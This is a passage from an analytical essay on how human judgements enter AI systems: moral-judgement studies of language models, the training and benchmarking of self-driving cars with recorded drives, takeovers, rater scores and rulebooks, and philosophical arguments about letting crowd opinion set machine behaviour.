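This resembles the pattern that Fraser and colleagues found in Delphi and attributed to its young, liberal labellers. But liberal labellers, liberal training text and a cautious developer would all produce much the same pattern. Models from the same company gave similar answers, which may reflect how each company fine-tunes its models, though companies also choose different training text. Kirgis says the study can't identify which stage of training is responsible, and suggests the loyalty result might come from training models to be honest, since loyalty often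 requires keeping quiet.

The group closest to a model also depends on the task. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with people who had rated content for moderation. On three of the datasets used to profile them, the models were closest to women aged 30–50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18–30 from sub-Saharan Africa. On a fourth, the closest groups varied from model to model. Women from Oceania probably did not supply most of the labels for these models, so a group can resemble a model without having had much to do with its training.

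Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared the whole spread of opinion. They took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum, each with about 32 people's verdicts on whether the writer had behaved acceptably, and asked each model for the same number of verdicts. Their measure is the difference between the two shares of "acceptable":

$$\Delta_i = \left| P_i^{\text{human}}(1) - P_i^{\text{LLM}}(1) \right|$$

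The best single models, from OpenAI, were off by 0.25 on average. They did well when people nearly all agreed, but were off by about 0.34 when people were evenly split.

Some of that increase comes from the measure itself. A model that always gives the majority's verdict scores 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do, without getting any worse at moral judgement. The OpenAI models did better than that on the most contested cases, so they reproduced some of the disagreement. The models also judged dilemmas that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten, whereas the people had judged the originals.

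Russo and colleagues then compared the values in models' and people's reasons. The ten most common values in the models' reasons, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values mentioned there. The top ten in people's reasons made up only 35.2%, although nine of the ten were the same. Part of this gap may arise because the study compared thousands of people with repeated answers from a few models, and one person asked 32 times would probably repeat themselves too. But when millions of people ask the same model for advice, they are in effect relying on a single source.

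### Agreement for different reasons

Most tests of a model's moral judgement check only whether its verdicts match people's. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 tests of moral judgement from 2020 to 2025. All but one scored verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer. Only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, even if it differed from the reference. Sixty-six used fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have seen in training, so a high score could partly reflect memorisation.

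Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested what verdicts leave out. They chose 500 cases from ETHICS, one of the datasets behind Delphi. Three people from a pool of five judged each case and, for most types of case, picked their reasons from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict 88–89% of the time. Pairs of people agreed with each other 88% of the time, though matching a majority is easier than matching an individual.

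The reasons differed more. In one case, someone asks whether you are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on how you pay a toll, while every model labelled it morally wrong. Across all the cases about duties and excuses, people's most common reason was that the excuse was irrelevant (38%), while the leading models' was that it was morally wrong (57%).

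A difference like this could affect how a system judges the next case. If the driver had borrowed the car instead of stealing it, the excuse would be just as irrelevant, but a system that had rejected it because of the theft might now accept it. A test that used only the stolen-car version would not detect this problem.

The study's figures on how much the judges' reasons overlap show a less stark contrast than its title suggests. A score of 1 means that two judges always chose the same reasons.

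| Reasons compared | Between people | Between people and models | Between the leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in everyday cases | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles in cases about duties | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| What is wrong with an excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Grounds for a claim of justice | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

People shared only slightly more of their reasons with one another than with the models. The models were notably similar to each other, especially on principles. The five people had broadly Central European backgrounds, so a different pool might have given different reasons. The toll-booth pattern is still good evidence that a model can match people's verdicts while citing different reasons. But people also reason differently from one another, which is partly why the models don't share a single human way of reasoning.

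### What this establishes about encoding

There is strong evidence that models can encode a group's values, in the sense of predicting its judgements. Russo and colleagues gave models the values that people usually cite on a topic, which improved the match with people's verdicts by 64.3% without retraining. *Learning Moral Diversity* found that training on individuals' labels also works.

Studies by Ali and colleagues and by Sana and colleagues give reasonable evidence that a model's outputs would differ if other people had rated its training data. There is less evidence that the outputs follow the raters' own judgements, and neither study used moral dilemmas. The effects Ali and colleagues measured were smaller than those of some technical choices.

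The claim that labelling gives a model an internal representation of the labellers' values has the least support. Christian and colleagues used word probabilities to trace a difference in values back to the base models, but those probabilities are still outputs. They say that finding out how a model inherits values will take tools that examine its internal workings. The reasons that Machidon and colleagues collected from models are also outputs, and may not be what produced the models' verdicts. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on different groups' moral judgements and compare their internal representations as well as their answers.

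## Human judgements in the training and scoring of self-driving cars

Much of the human judgement in driving research concerns ordinary manoeuvres rather than whom to spare in a crash. Suppose a delivery truck has stopped in a self-driving car's lane, and the car can either wait or cross a double yellow line to get round it. To teach the car which to do, a developer can train it to copy recorded drivers, use data from moments when a driver took over from the software, or ask people to rate possible paths. These methods draw on different people, so the car could learn to act differently depending on which is used.

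### Copying recorded drivers

Imitation learning is supervised learning from recorded drives. The model receives camera images and learns to predict the path the car took over the next few seconds. If most recorded drivers crossed the line to pass a stopped truck, the model will learn to cross it too.

The model learns from what drivers did, which may not be what they think a car should do. Bindley (2025) interviewed a San Francisco business owner for *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. The owner rolls through stop signs when she thinks it is safe but doesn't entirely trust a robotaxi to judge the risk, so a car that copied her driving would do something she has doubts about.

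A recording also contains only one choice. If the driver crossed the line, nothing in the data indicates whether waiting would have been almost as good or much worse. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, fill this gap by bending each recorded path into many alternatives and simulating them in the recorded traffic. The simulator scores each path with a formula from a public benchmark:

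$$J = N \times D \times \frac{5P + 5T + 2C}{12}$$

Here $N$ is 1 if the car causes no collision, and $D$ is 1 if it stays on the drivable surface. $P$ measures progress, $T$ the time left before a possible collision and $C$ comfort, each from 0 to 1. A path with 60% of the possible progress and full marks for everything else scores 0.83. A path with no safety margin ($T = 0$) and full marks for everything else scores 0.58. The benchmark's designers, not drivers, chose these weights, which express the designers' view that progress matters as much as the safety margin and two and a half times as much as comfort.

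Software did some of the recorded driving. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, released a dataset in 2025 that mixes manual and autonomous driving. A model that learns to copy this driving partly copies Waymo's existing software.

Language models can also supply the examples. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaDrive*, argue that models trained on normal driving often learn a single conservative pattern. To add variety, they used GPT-4o-mini to generate paths for nine kinds of passenger, such as someone in a hurry who can't tolerate bumps, and GPT-4o to check the results. Thirteen people matched the paths and descriptions to the right kind of passenger 85.7% of the time. This suggests that people can recognise the styles, but the idea of how a hurried passenger wants to travel still came from a language model.

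### Learning from takeovers

A driver who takes control from the software judges that something about its driving is unacceptable or soon will be. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 such takeovers, made by drivers and safety testers in production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. About 36% of the takeovers in the raw recordings concerned navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% avoiding obstacles. A driver who takes over because the car is about to miss a turning is not making a moral judgement.

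Drivers also take over too late, or when the software's plan was fine. A driver stuck behind the delivery truck might lose patience and take over a second before the car would have gone round on its own. A model that simply copied takeovers could learn to react late or to abandon good plans.

Ren and colleagues treat a takeover as a sign that something was wrong, without assuming that the driver's response was right. For moments in the six seconds before each takeover, their software generates alternative paths. Some are variations on the model's own plans, and others begin the driver's correction between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier. A separate model learns to score the paths, partly by making this penalty small:

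$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,s(\tau^*) - \tilde{s}}\right)$$

The recorded path's score is $s(\tau^*)$, and $\tilde{s}$ is a kind of average of the alternatives' scores. The penalty is 0.69 when the two are equal and 0.31 when the recorded path scores 1 lower, so training lowers the scores of paths that led to a takeover. The scoring model also learns from ordinary driving, which helps it tell good alternatives from bad ones. An alternative replaces the recorded path in the training data only if it scores more than 0.1 higher. This happened about 34% of the time in a sample of the data.

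The researchers tested the method in 587 simulated situations rebuilt from real takeovers, where success meant producing a valid path without hitting anything. The original model succeeded in 70.9% of them, a model that copied the drivers directly in 75.3%, and the new method in 81.6%. Direct copying did slightly worse than the original when another car cut in (84.9% against 86.9%), a difference of only about five cases. The test shows that the cars crashed less in simulation, but it did not measure whether the drivers who had taken over would have been happy with the new driving.

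Only someone in the driver's seat can take over from the car. A cyclist who thinks the car passed too close leaves no record, and neither does a driver behind who is tired of waiting. Takeover data may therefore favour the people inside the car, as labels do when a manufacturer asks people which car they would buy.

### Rating possible paths

People can also rate driving options that nobody took. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo collected such ratings for its 2025 dataset, which contains 4,021 segments of rare events, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. Software searched driving records for these events, and people checked the results. In one trial of the search, about 0.03% of 6.4 million miles passed both stages.

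A rater watches the video and picks the moment when the car has to make an important decision. A model proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows these to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. The rater chooses three. At least one must be a path they consider appropriate, while the others should show different behaviour and may be worse. Each path starts with 10 points, and the rater deducts points for its faults.

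| Criterion | Deduction | The trade-off it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: collisions, near misses and other unsafe conditions | 2 | Taking a risk costs more than losing time |
| Legality: breaking any traffic law | 2 | Breaking the law costs more than losing time |
| Reaction time: responding too late | 2 | Waiting to be certain costs as much as taking a risk |
| Braking necessity: sudden, needless or overcautious braking | 1 | Caution can be excessive, but costs less than recklessness |
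| Efficiency: hesitation, needless lane changes or overreaction | 1 | Progress matters, but less than safety or the law |

Crossing the double line to pass the delivery truck breaks a traffic law and scores 8. Waiting behind the truck loses a point for efficiency and scores 9, so it rates higher. But obstructing traffic can also be illegal, and a rater who counts waiting as obstruction will deduct another 2 points. Waiting then scores 7, below crossing. The scale ranks legality above progress, but someone still has to decide which law matters more when two conflict.

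The deductions also look too coarse to reflect serious harm. Taken literally, the scale gives a path with only a near miss an 8, the same score as a path with only an illegal turn on an empty road. Both scores are above 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. Actual scores are probably more sensible than the basic scale suggests, because raters may deduct more when several faults occur together, and a path that leads to a crash will often have several.

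Xu and colleagues call the raters trained experts but don't report how many there were or where they lived. Their backgrounds may not matter much if they all applied the criteria in the same way. For example, if Waymo raised the deduction for lost progress from 1 point to 3, crossing would score higher than waiting, whatever the raters thought. The scores are largely an extension of Waymo's judgement, in Coyne's sense, though the raters' views can affect them where the criteria are vague.

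### From three ratings to a score

A model will rarely predict exactly one of the three rated paths, so Waymo's Rater Feedback Score gives credit for coming close. For each rated path, the credit is

$$s \times 0.1^{\max\left\{\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right) - 1,\ 0\right\}}$$

where $s$ is the rater's score. The two $\Delta$ terms measure how far the model's prediction is from the rated path, along the road and to the side, and the two $\tau$ terms are the errors allowed in each direction. A prediction within both limits earns the full score. Outside them, the credit shrinks quickly, reaching a tenth of the rater's score when the error is twice the limit. The software calculates this at three and five seconds, keeps the best credit at each time, and averages the two. It raises any result below 4 to 4.

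For a car travelling at 11 metres per second (about 25 mph) or faster, the sideways limit is 1 metre at three seconds and 1.8 metres at five. Suppose a rater gave 8 points to a path round the truck, and a model predicts a similar path. At three seconds the prediction is half a metre to the side of the rated path, so it scores 8. At five seconds it is 2.16 metres to the side, or 1.2 times the limit, so it scores $8 \times 0.1^{0.2}$, about 5.0. If the other rated paths are too far away to matter, the final score is about 6.5.

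The scoring has two weaknesses. First, the limits don't depend on what is near the car, though 1.8 metres can be the difference between passing a cyclist and hitting one. Second, the minimum score is 4, so a prediction that matches a path rated 2 gets the same score as one that drives straight into the truck, far from any rated path. A high average score is decent evidence that a model usually chooses manoeuvres the raters approved of, but weaker evidence about how bad its failures are.

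### How a benchmark shapes what people build

Waymo released ratings for only the 479 segments in the validation set. It withheld the ratings for the 1,505 test segments so that it could use them to score entries in a public competition. The 2,037 training segments come only with the path the car took. The ratings are therefore meant for evaluating models, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that Waymo's own robotaxis learn from them.

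A benchmark can still influence how cars drive, because researchers keep the designs that score well, so it matters which measure they use. Among 19 competition entries, those that stayed closest to the recorded driving tended to have better Rater Feedback Scores, but the relationship was weak. WayNet, one of the most accurate imitators, scored well below most of the other entries. A team using the ratings would probably have dropped WayNet, but might have kept it if they had judged designs only by how well they copied drivers.

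Some researchers also train directly on the score. Poutine, a competition entry, was trained with it as the reward in a final stage and scored 7.99. AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path, scored 7.56. Poutine also improved more from this stage than AutoVLA did, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to Poutine's reward. That is plausible, but the two models were also trained on different datasets, so the reward may not account for the whole difference in their final scores.

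The benchmark's influence may already extend to real vehicles. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *NTR*, describe a training method that raised their model's Rater Feedback Score from 7.71 to 8.00, or to 8.05 when they combined two copies. They also built the method into the planning software of a real vehicle. The paper cites the benchmark results as evidence that the method works, so Waymo's criteria are part of the case for a design that other people then put in a car.

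### Writing the priorities down

Developers can also state their priorities explicitly. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe an approach they used for the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company. A rule is a function that measures how badly a path violates some requirement, with 0 meaning full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Path $x$ is at least as good as path $y$ if

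$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some higher rule } r' \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In other words, a path may break one rule more than its rival does only if it does better on a more important rule.

One of the paper's examples is close to the case of the delivery truck. The most important rule is not to get stuck behind an obstacle. Staying in the lane and keeping a safe distance from the obstacle come next, with neither ranked above the other, and taking a short path comes last. Under this ranking, the car should go round the truck rather than wait. But if there is just enough room to squeeze past without crossing the line, the rulebook doesn't yet determine which the car should do. It will squeeze past if the developer ranks lane-keeping above distance, and cross the line if the developer ranks distance higher.

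In the most contentious example, a car can't stop in time to avoid an obstacle in its lane, and swerving would take it into an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. There is a good argument for this, since drivers in the other lane rely on cars not swerving into them. But the ordering is absolute, so the car would accept a severe collision caused by someone else to avoid a minor one that was its own fault, even if far more people got hurt. The ordering also suits the company, which is more likely to have to pay for collisions that are its fault. The simulator score that Rao and colleagues use has a similar bias, because its collision term counts only collisions that are the car's fault.

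The values in a rulebook come from the experts who write it. Censi and colleagues would prefer the important priorities to come from national regulations based on public debate. They also suggest learning some details from data, such as how much room to leave when passing, so that cars match local driving habits. Because the safety rules rank highest, bad data about local habits could not override them. Their suggested rule for unavoidable collisions with people measures the energy transferred to human bodies and does not distinguish between a doctor and a homeless person.

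### Checking the priorities against a crowd

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a written rulebook agrees with other people's judgements. The team, based mainly at Motional, a self-driving company in Boston, created 92 simulated traffic scenarios with several ways of driving through each. Sixty-five online workers watched pairs of videos and chose the one with the more reasonable driving, giving 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs. The workers had to have driven at least 20,000 miles in North America, so the crowd included nobody who gets around only on foot or by bicycle.

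The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to rank the ways of driving from these answers. The typical worker agreed with the resulting order on 84.1% of pairs. Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the answers. The rulebook left some pairs unranked, so the researchers added a small model, trained on the workers' answers, to rank those.

*ScenicRules*, by Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), tests a newer rulebook on the same data. The rulebook groups its rules and puts preventing collisions first, followed by staying on the correct part of the road, keeping a safe distance and speed, driving predictably, and guarding against possible future dangers.

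| What chose between the two videos | Agreement with the crowd's order |
|---|---|
| 2021 rulebook, with a small trained model for unranked pairs | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression trained on the answers | 79.1% |
| Fixed rulebook of Chang and colleagues | 80.9% |
| Random forest trained on the answers | 82.3% |
| Typical individual worker | 84.1% |
| Rulebook of Chang and colleagues, reordered for each scenario | About 86% |

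For this sort of driving, priorities that experts wrote down in advance matched the crowd's answers almost as well as models trained on those answers did. That is a good argument for using written priorities, because anyone can read them and object to them.

The trained models also made a worse mistake. In one pair of videos, the car hit a pedestrian in one video and another vehicle in the other. Of 34 workers, 29 thought that hitting the vehicle was more reasonable. Both the logistic regression and the random forest, the most accurate of the trained models, rated hitting the pedestrian as more reasonable, even though they were trained on the same crowd's answers. The rulebook gave the correct answer because it ranks protecting pedestrians and cyclists above everything else.

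But a strict order of rules can give too much weight to minor violations. In another pair, the car either passed very close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 workers preferred straying slightly, but the 2021 rulebook ranks staying on the correct side above keeping a distance, however small the breach. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule that fall below some threshold, which the crowd's answers could help to set.

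Chang and colleagues attribute much of their rulebook's disagreement with the crowd to disagreement among the workers, but this is only part of the explanation. A good model could predict the whole crowd's verdict better than a typical member does, so the 84.1% is not an upper limit. The improvement to about 86% suggests that people's priorities also depend on the situation, though the researchers seem to have chosen the rule order for each scenario using the same answers they scored it on, which would inflate the result.

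In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The fixed rulebook favoured changing lanes to give them more room, but most workers wanted the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The rule about distance does not account for who is responsible.

Small technical details also affect the rulebook's choices. When Chang and colleagues changed a test to require only the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road, 69 of those choices changed.

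### Whether crash dilemmas reach the road

None of this work shows that a car on the road uses the public's answers to crash dilemmas. The voting system built from the Moral Machine's data is a research design. Waymo's raters scored ways of driving, and the drivers in China corrected the car they were in. Neither group had to say whether a car should spare a child or an adult.

The pair of videos with the pedestrian and the other vehicle comes closest, since a company asked a crowd to compare two collisions. But Helou and colleagues used their dataset only to evaluate rules and models, and the crowd chose between a pedestrian and a vehicle, not between kinds of people.

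These papers are weak evidence of what companies do in private, because companies publish only part of how their cars work. Even Censi and colleagues, who say that nuTonomy's cars use rulebooks, warn that their examples are not the company's exact specification. A company could be using crash-dilemma answers without saying so, but these papers contain no sign of it.

### Who sets the driving style

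Companies openly choose how assertively their cars drive. Waymo's robotaxis were known for driving very politely, but in 2025 people in San Francisco noticed them changing lanes more boldly and pulling away faster. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand the service in such a busy city, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

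Ludwick's example was a stopped delivery truck. A driver should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either, and a person would go around the truck. Waymo's cars now do the same. Ludwick appealed to what people do, but Waymo decided that this habit was worth copying. Bindley doesn't report how Waymo made the change, so it is unclear whether human ratings or takeovers had any part in it.

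Assertive driving may well be better overall. A car that blocks a lane can push other drivers into risky manoeuvres, and one regular passenger said she now had no problem taking a Waymo downtown. Waymo also reported that, compared with human drivers, its cars have 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. But that figure covers its overall record, so it can't show whether the change in style made the cars safer or more dangerous.

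Tesla lets drivers choose among driving styles. In October 2025 it added a profile called "Mad Max" to Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. In the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, Tesla promises "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing "Hurry" profile. According to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025), some drivers reported that cars using the profile could exceed the speed limit. Tesla designed the profiles and the driver picks one, so both influence how the car treats other road users.

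The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked Tesla for information about the profile and said the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a wider investigation into Full Self-Driving. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025) reports that the investigation covered about 2.9 million vehicles and 58 incidents, including cars running red lights and driving in the wrong direction.

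Waymo's cars have no driver to hold responsible. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn. An operator apologised through a speaker and promised to look into it, but state law at the time did not let the officers ticket a car without a driver.

Regulators have since intervened over other failures. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behaviour around school buses. Waymo had already recalled its software to stop its cars from passing buses with their stop signs out. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo said the fix was fully in place. The same month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo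 off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". Waymo linked the order to incidents in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

A car may pass a school bus because it failed to recognise the situation, whatever driving style its makers intended, so these cases are not evidence that the assertive style was a mistake. They do show regulators acting on specific dangers and breaches of the law, whereas an assertive style can affect people without breaking any rule. Marc Schreiber, a San Francisco pedestrian, told Bindley that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it. He guessed that the company had made its cars more aggressive, and said he had preferred them when they followed the rules strictly. As a pedestrian, he could neither take control of the car nor choose its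 driving style.

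## Whether collected opinions should decide what a machine does

We could ask many people how self-driving cars should behave and have the cars follow their answers, instead of letting a company such as Waymo decide. That would give more people a say, but it needs a defence because a popular answer can still be bad.

### The case for asking many people

Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi with a method that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951. As they describe it, a philosopher would present many moral situations to many people and look for patterns in their judgements, which would reveal the values those people already hold. Nobody could do this on a large scale at the time, but crowdsourcing and neural networks now make it practical.

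In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) counts only the moral judgements of "competent" people. They need only normal intelligence, but they must know the relevant facts, be willing to change their minds, watch for their own biases and be able to imagine each of the conflicting interests as their own. Their judgement must concern a real conflict and follow a careful inquiry in which everyone affected can state their side. They must have nothing to gain or lose from the judgement and feel certain of it, and other competent judges must reach the same answer in similar cases. If competent judges disagree, Rawls thinks it unreasonable to be confident in any of their answers.

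The Moral Machine's data would fail this test, because Rawls excluded hypothetical cases. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, similarly argues that philosophers design dilemmas to prompt intuitions, so matching people's answers to them can't establish that an algorithm is moral. Delphi's training data does better, since much of it started from real people's accounts of everyday conflicts, though the workers usually read only one side. In the airport example, where labellers split seven to three, Rawls would probably have used neither answer. Full-consensus filtering comes closest to this part of his method.

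Jiang and colleagues also argue that learning from examples leaves researchers less room to impose their own values. Someone who writes rules has to decide which principles to consider, while someone who collects judgements can leave more of that to the people answering. This advantage is real but smaller than it looks, because the Moral Machine's designers still chose which attributes to vary, and in the braking example the voting rule determined whether the car braked or swerved. Choices like these are harder to see than a rule an engineer has written down.

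The most practical argument, made in *The Moral Psychology of AI*, is that even if ethicists agreed on the best principles for self-driving cars, their work would achieve nothing if many people disagreed strongly enough to refuse the cars. Suppose a car that sometimes risks its passengers to protect others would cut road deaths by 50% if everyone used it, and one that always prioritizes its passengers would cut them by 40%. If 20% of people would buy the first car and 60% the second, and the benefit is proportional to sales, the first would cut deaths by 10% and the second by 24%.

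That is a good reason to take opinion into account, but it doesn't make the opinion right. It also gives most of the influence to buyers, because a pedestrian who dislikes how the cars behave but isn't buying one can't object by refusing to buy.

### Principles that correct judgements

Collecting more answers from a crowd won't remove a prejudice that the whole crowd shares. Jiang and colleagues say that Rawls later amended his method to deal with this. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that ethics has to "work from both ends". Sometimes we should change a principle that conflicts with our judgements, and sometimes we should reject a widely held judgement that conflicts with a principle of justice. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium.

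The 1951 article already contains part of the idea, since Rawls does not treat competent people's judgements as final there. One of his tests for a principle is whether people still find it reasonable when it conflicts with some of their judgements. His example is that we often blame people for traits they could not have changed, but may withdraw the blame when someone points out that it conflicts with a principle we accept.

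In Rawls's example, the people who made the judgement reconsider it themselves, an opportunity Delphi's labellers never had. When the developers added written rules, the software could override a label, but no labeller heard the reason or had a chance to answer it. The result may well be better, but the labellers didn't agree to it after open discussion, as Rawls wanted.

### Why an average judgement can be wrong

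Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to treating the average view as the correct one. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model trained on people's judgements can at best reproduce what a particular population thinks at a particular time.
2. Most of a population can be wrong. Many people once defended slavery, and in some parts of Europe a majority still holds anti-Roma views.
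3. So the fact that a judgement is typical does not make it correct.

In an earlier paper, Jiang and colleagues suggest a possible reply without committing to it. If there are objective moral truths, the average of many judgements may approach them, just as the average of many guesses can come close to the number of marbles in a jar. Talat and colleagues reject this kind of comparison. A crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox can be very accurate, but we know this only because someone can weigh the ox.

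The comparison also fails if people make the same mistake. Suppose each of $N$ people's answers contains a shared error $b$ and a personal error that varies independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

Asking more people shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. If everyone in a town grew up with the same prejudice, surveying the whole town would give a very precise estimate of the prejudiced answer. Weighing the ox would reveal $b$.

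Talat and colleagues also argue that conflicting judgements can't produce a coherent moral framework. This argument seems weaker because, as Jiang and colleagues reply, moral philosophers often start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. But philosophers settle the conflicts by giving reasons, while training settles them mostly by how often each answer occurs.

The argument about averages is sound, but it also applies to other decision-makers, including legislatures, which have approved of slavery too. Talat and colleagues' more distinctive point is that moral views improve through dissent, and a trained model gives dissenters nobody to argue with. They call this "populism without democracy". A developer could collect new labels every year to track changes in opinion, but someone the model treats unfairly needs a way to object before most people agree that the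 treatment is unfair.

### A choice repeated in every car

In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, Jaques (2019) argues that the Moral Machine asks the wrong question. Visitors to the site judge one crash at a time, but a manufacturer would install the resulting rule in every car, and people would adapt to it. A choice that seems acceptable in one crash can have terrible effects when every car makes it. Jaques writes that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy", and concludes that we should ask what kind of world the policy would create.

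Many people would swerve to save a baby even if it meant hitting an elderly person. Jaques imagines a supermarket car park where every car follows that rule. Children could run about safely, but older people would risk their lives by going shopping. If cars instead swerved onto the pavement to avoid anyone in the road, walking in the road would become safer than walking on the pavement. A rule of sparing only those who cross legally would in effect punish jaywalking with death.

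The car park example is exaggerated, since a car moving at walking pace can nearly always stop. But a preference about crashes could also influence routine driving. A car passing between a child and an older person might always leave slightly more room for the child. Each difference would be tiny, but it would disadvantage the same people every day.

Inconsistency also matters more in a policy than in one person's decisions. A tired driver who misjudges a crossing affects a few people, and other drivers make different mistakes, but a quirk in a fleet's software recurs in every car that meets the same conditions. Delphi labelled torturing a cat in secret "cruel", but "okay" if others don't see it. A person who said both would be confused, but would probably notice the contradiction if shown the two answers together.

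The public can still be consulted, but the questions should be about rules and their effects. Jaques hopes to design a survey that does this and is as much fun as the Moral Machine. Jaques also points out that the choice between two victims may be avoidable. A city can add crossings, guardrails and better sightlines so that the choice rarely arises, and chance may be the fairest way to settle the remaining cases.

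### Age, status and equal treatment

Majorities sometimes want a machine to discriminate. Awad and colleagues reported that visitors to the Moral Machine favoured the young over the old and, less strongly, executives over homeless people. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government published rules for automated driving. Under Rule 9, a car in an unavoidable accident must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

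The argument for putting such a rule above a survey is that everyone has an equal claim to protection, which other people's preferences cannot remove. A car that spares executives before other people violates that claim. If this is right, a larger or more representative survey would not make it acceptable to favour executives.

Bigman and Gray tested whether people want this discrimination. They recruited people in the US and UK, roughly matched to each population, and excluded 647 who failed attention checks. They randomly assigned the remaining 2,352 to one of two versions of a survey about how to program self-driving cars. The first group had to say which of two kinds of people a car should kill to save the other. The second group could also choose to treat both equally. In the first group, 87.7% would save women over men, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it for men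 and women.

The equal option may have appealed to people because it didn't mention killing, so Bigman and Gray asked 843 other Americans whether cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most still said yes. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as how many people are in danger, to one that also considers age, gender and status.

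In a published reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argue that the wording still mattered. With the less attractive wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. They also analysed the slider answers of 585,531 Moral Machine visitors, who could ask for equal treatment by choosing the middle position.

| Attribute | Favoured in forced choices | Share wanting equal treatment, Bigman and Gray | Most common slider answer |
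|---|---|---|---|
| Age | The young | About 80% | Favour the young |
| Gender | Women | 92.6% | Equal |
| Fitness | The fit | 88.8% | Equal |
| Social status | Higher status | 84.7% | Equal |
| Obeying the law | Legal crossers | Under 47% | Favour legal crossers |

Both methods are biased. Bigman and Gray's first wording made equality sound attractive. The sliders started at an estimate of each visitor's preferences from the dilemmas they had just answered, and this probably pulled the results towards the forced choices. The reply shows similar results for visitors who moved the slider in question, but people often move only a short way from a suggested answer.

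The two sides agree on status. Awad and colleagues concede that the forced choices may reveal a bias that visitors would not want a car to act on. A car trained on those choices would therefore break rule 9 and go against what most people say they want.

A preference for the young is harder to judge, because it has a respectable argument behind it: everyone who is old has already had the chance to be young. No similar argument works for favouring executives over homeless people. A majority for the young might therefore reflect a reason rather than a prejudice, and counting clicks can't show which. The commission ruled out the preference anyway, and Jaques's car park suggests why that may be wise even if the argument has some force.

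### Whose answer should set the waiting time

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that we don't need to discover the true morality before building AI systems. People will go on disagreeing about it, so the task is to find principles they could accept as fair despite their different beliefs. Whose values to use then becomes a question of who takes part in the process and what power each of them has.

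Consider a driverless car that has stopped for a pedestrian who is standing at the kerb and can't decide whether to cross. If the car sets off too soon, the pedestrian may step out just as it moves, forcing it to brake hard and frightening them. If it waits too long, it delays its passenger and everyone behind. A simple model of the total cost of waiting $t$ seconds is

$$C(t) = t + h\,p_0\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

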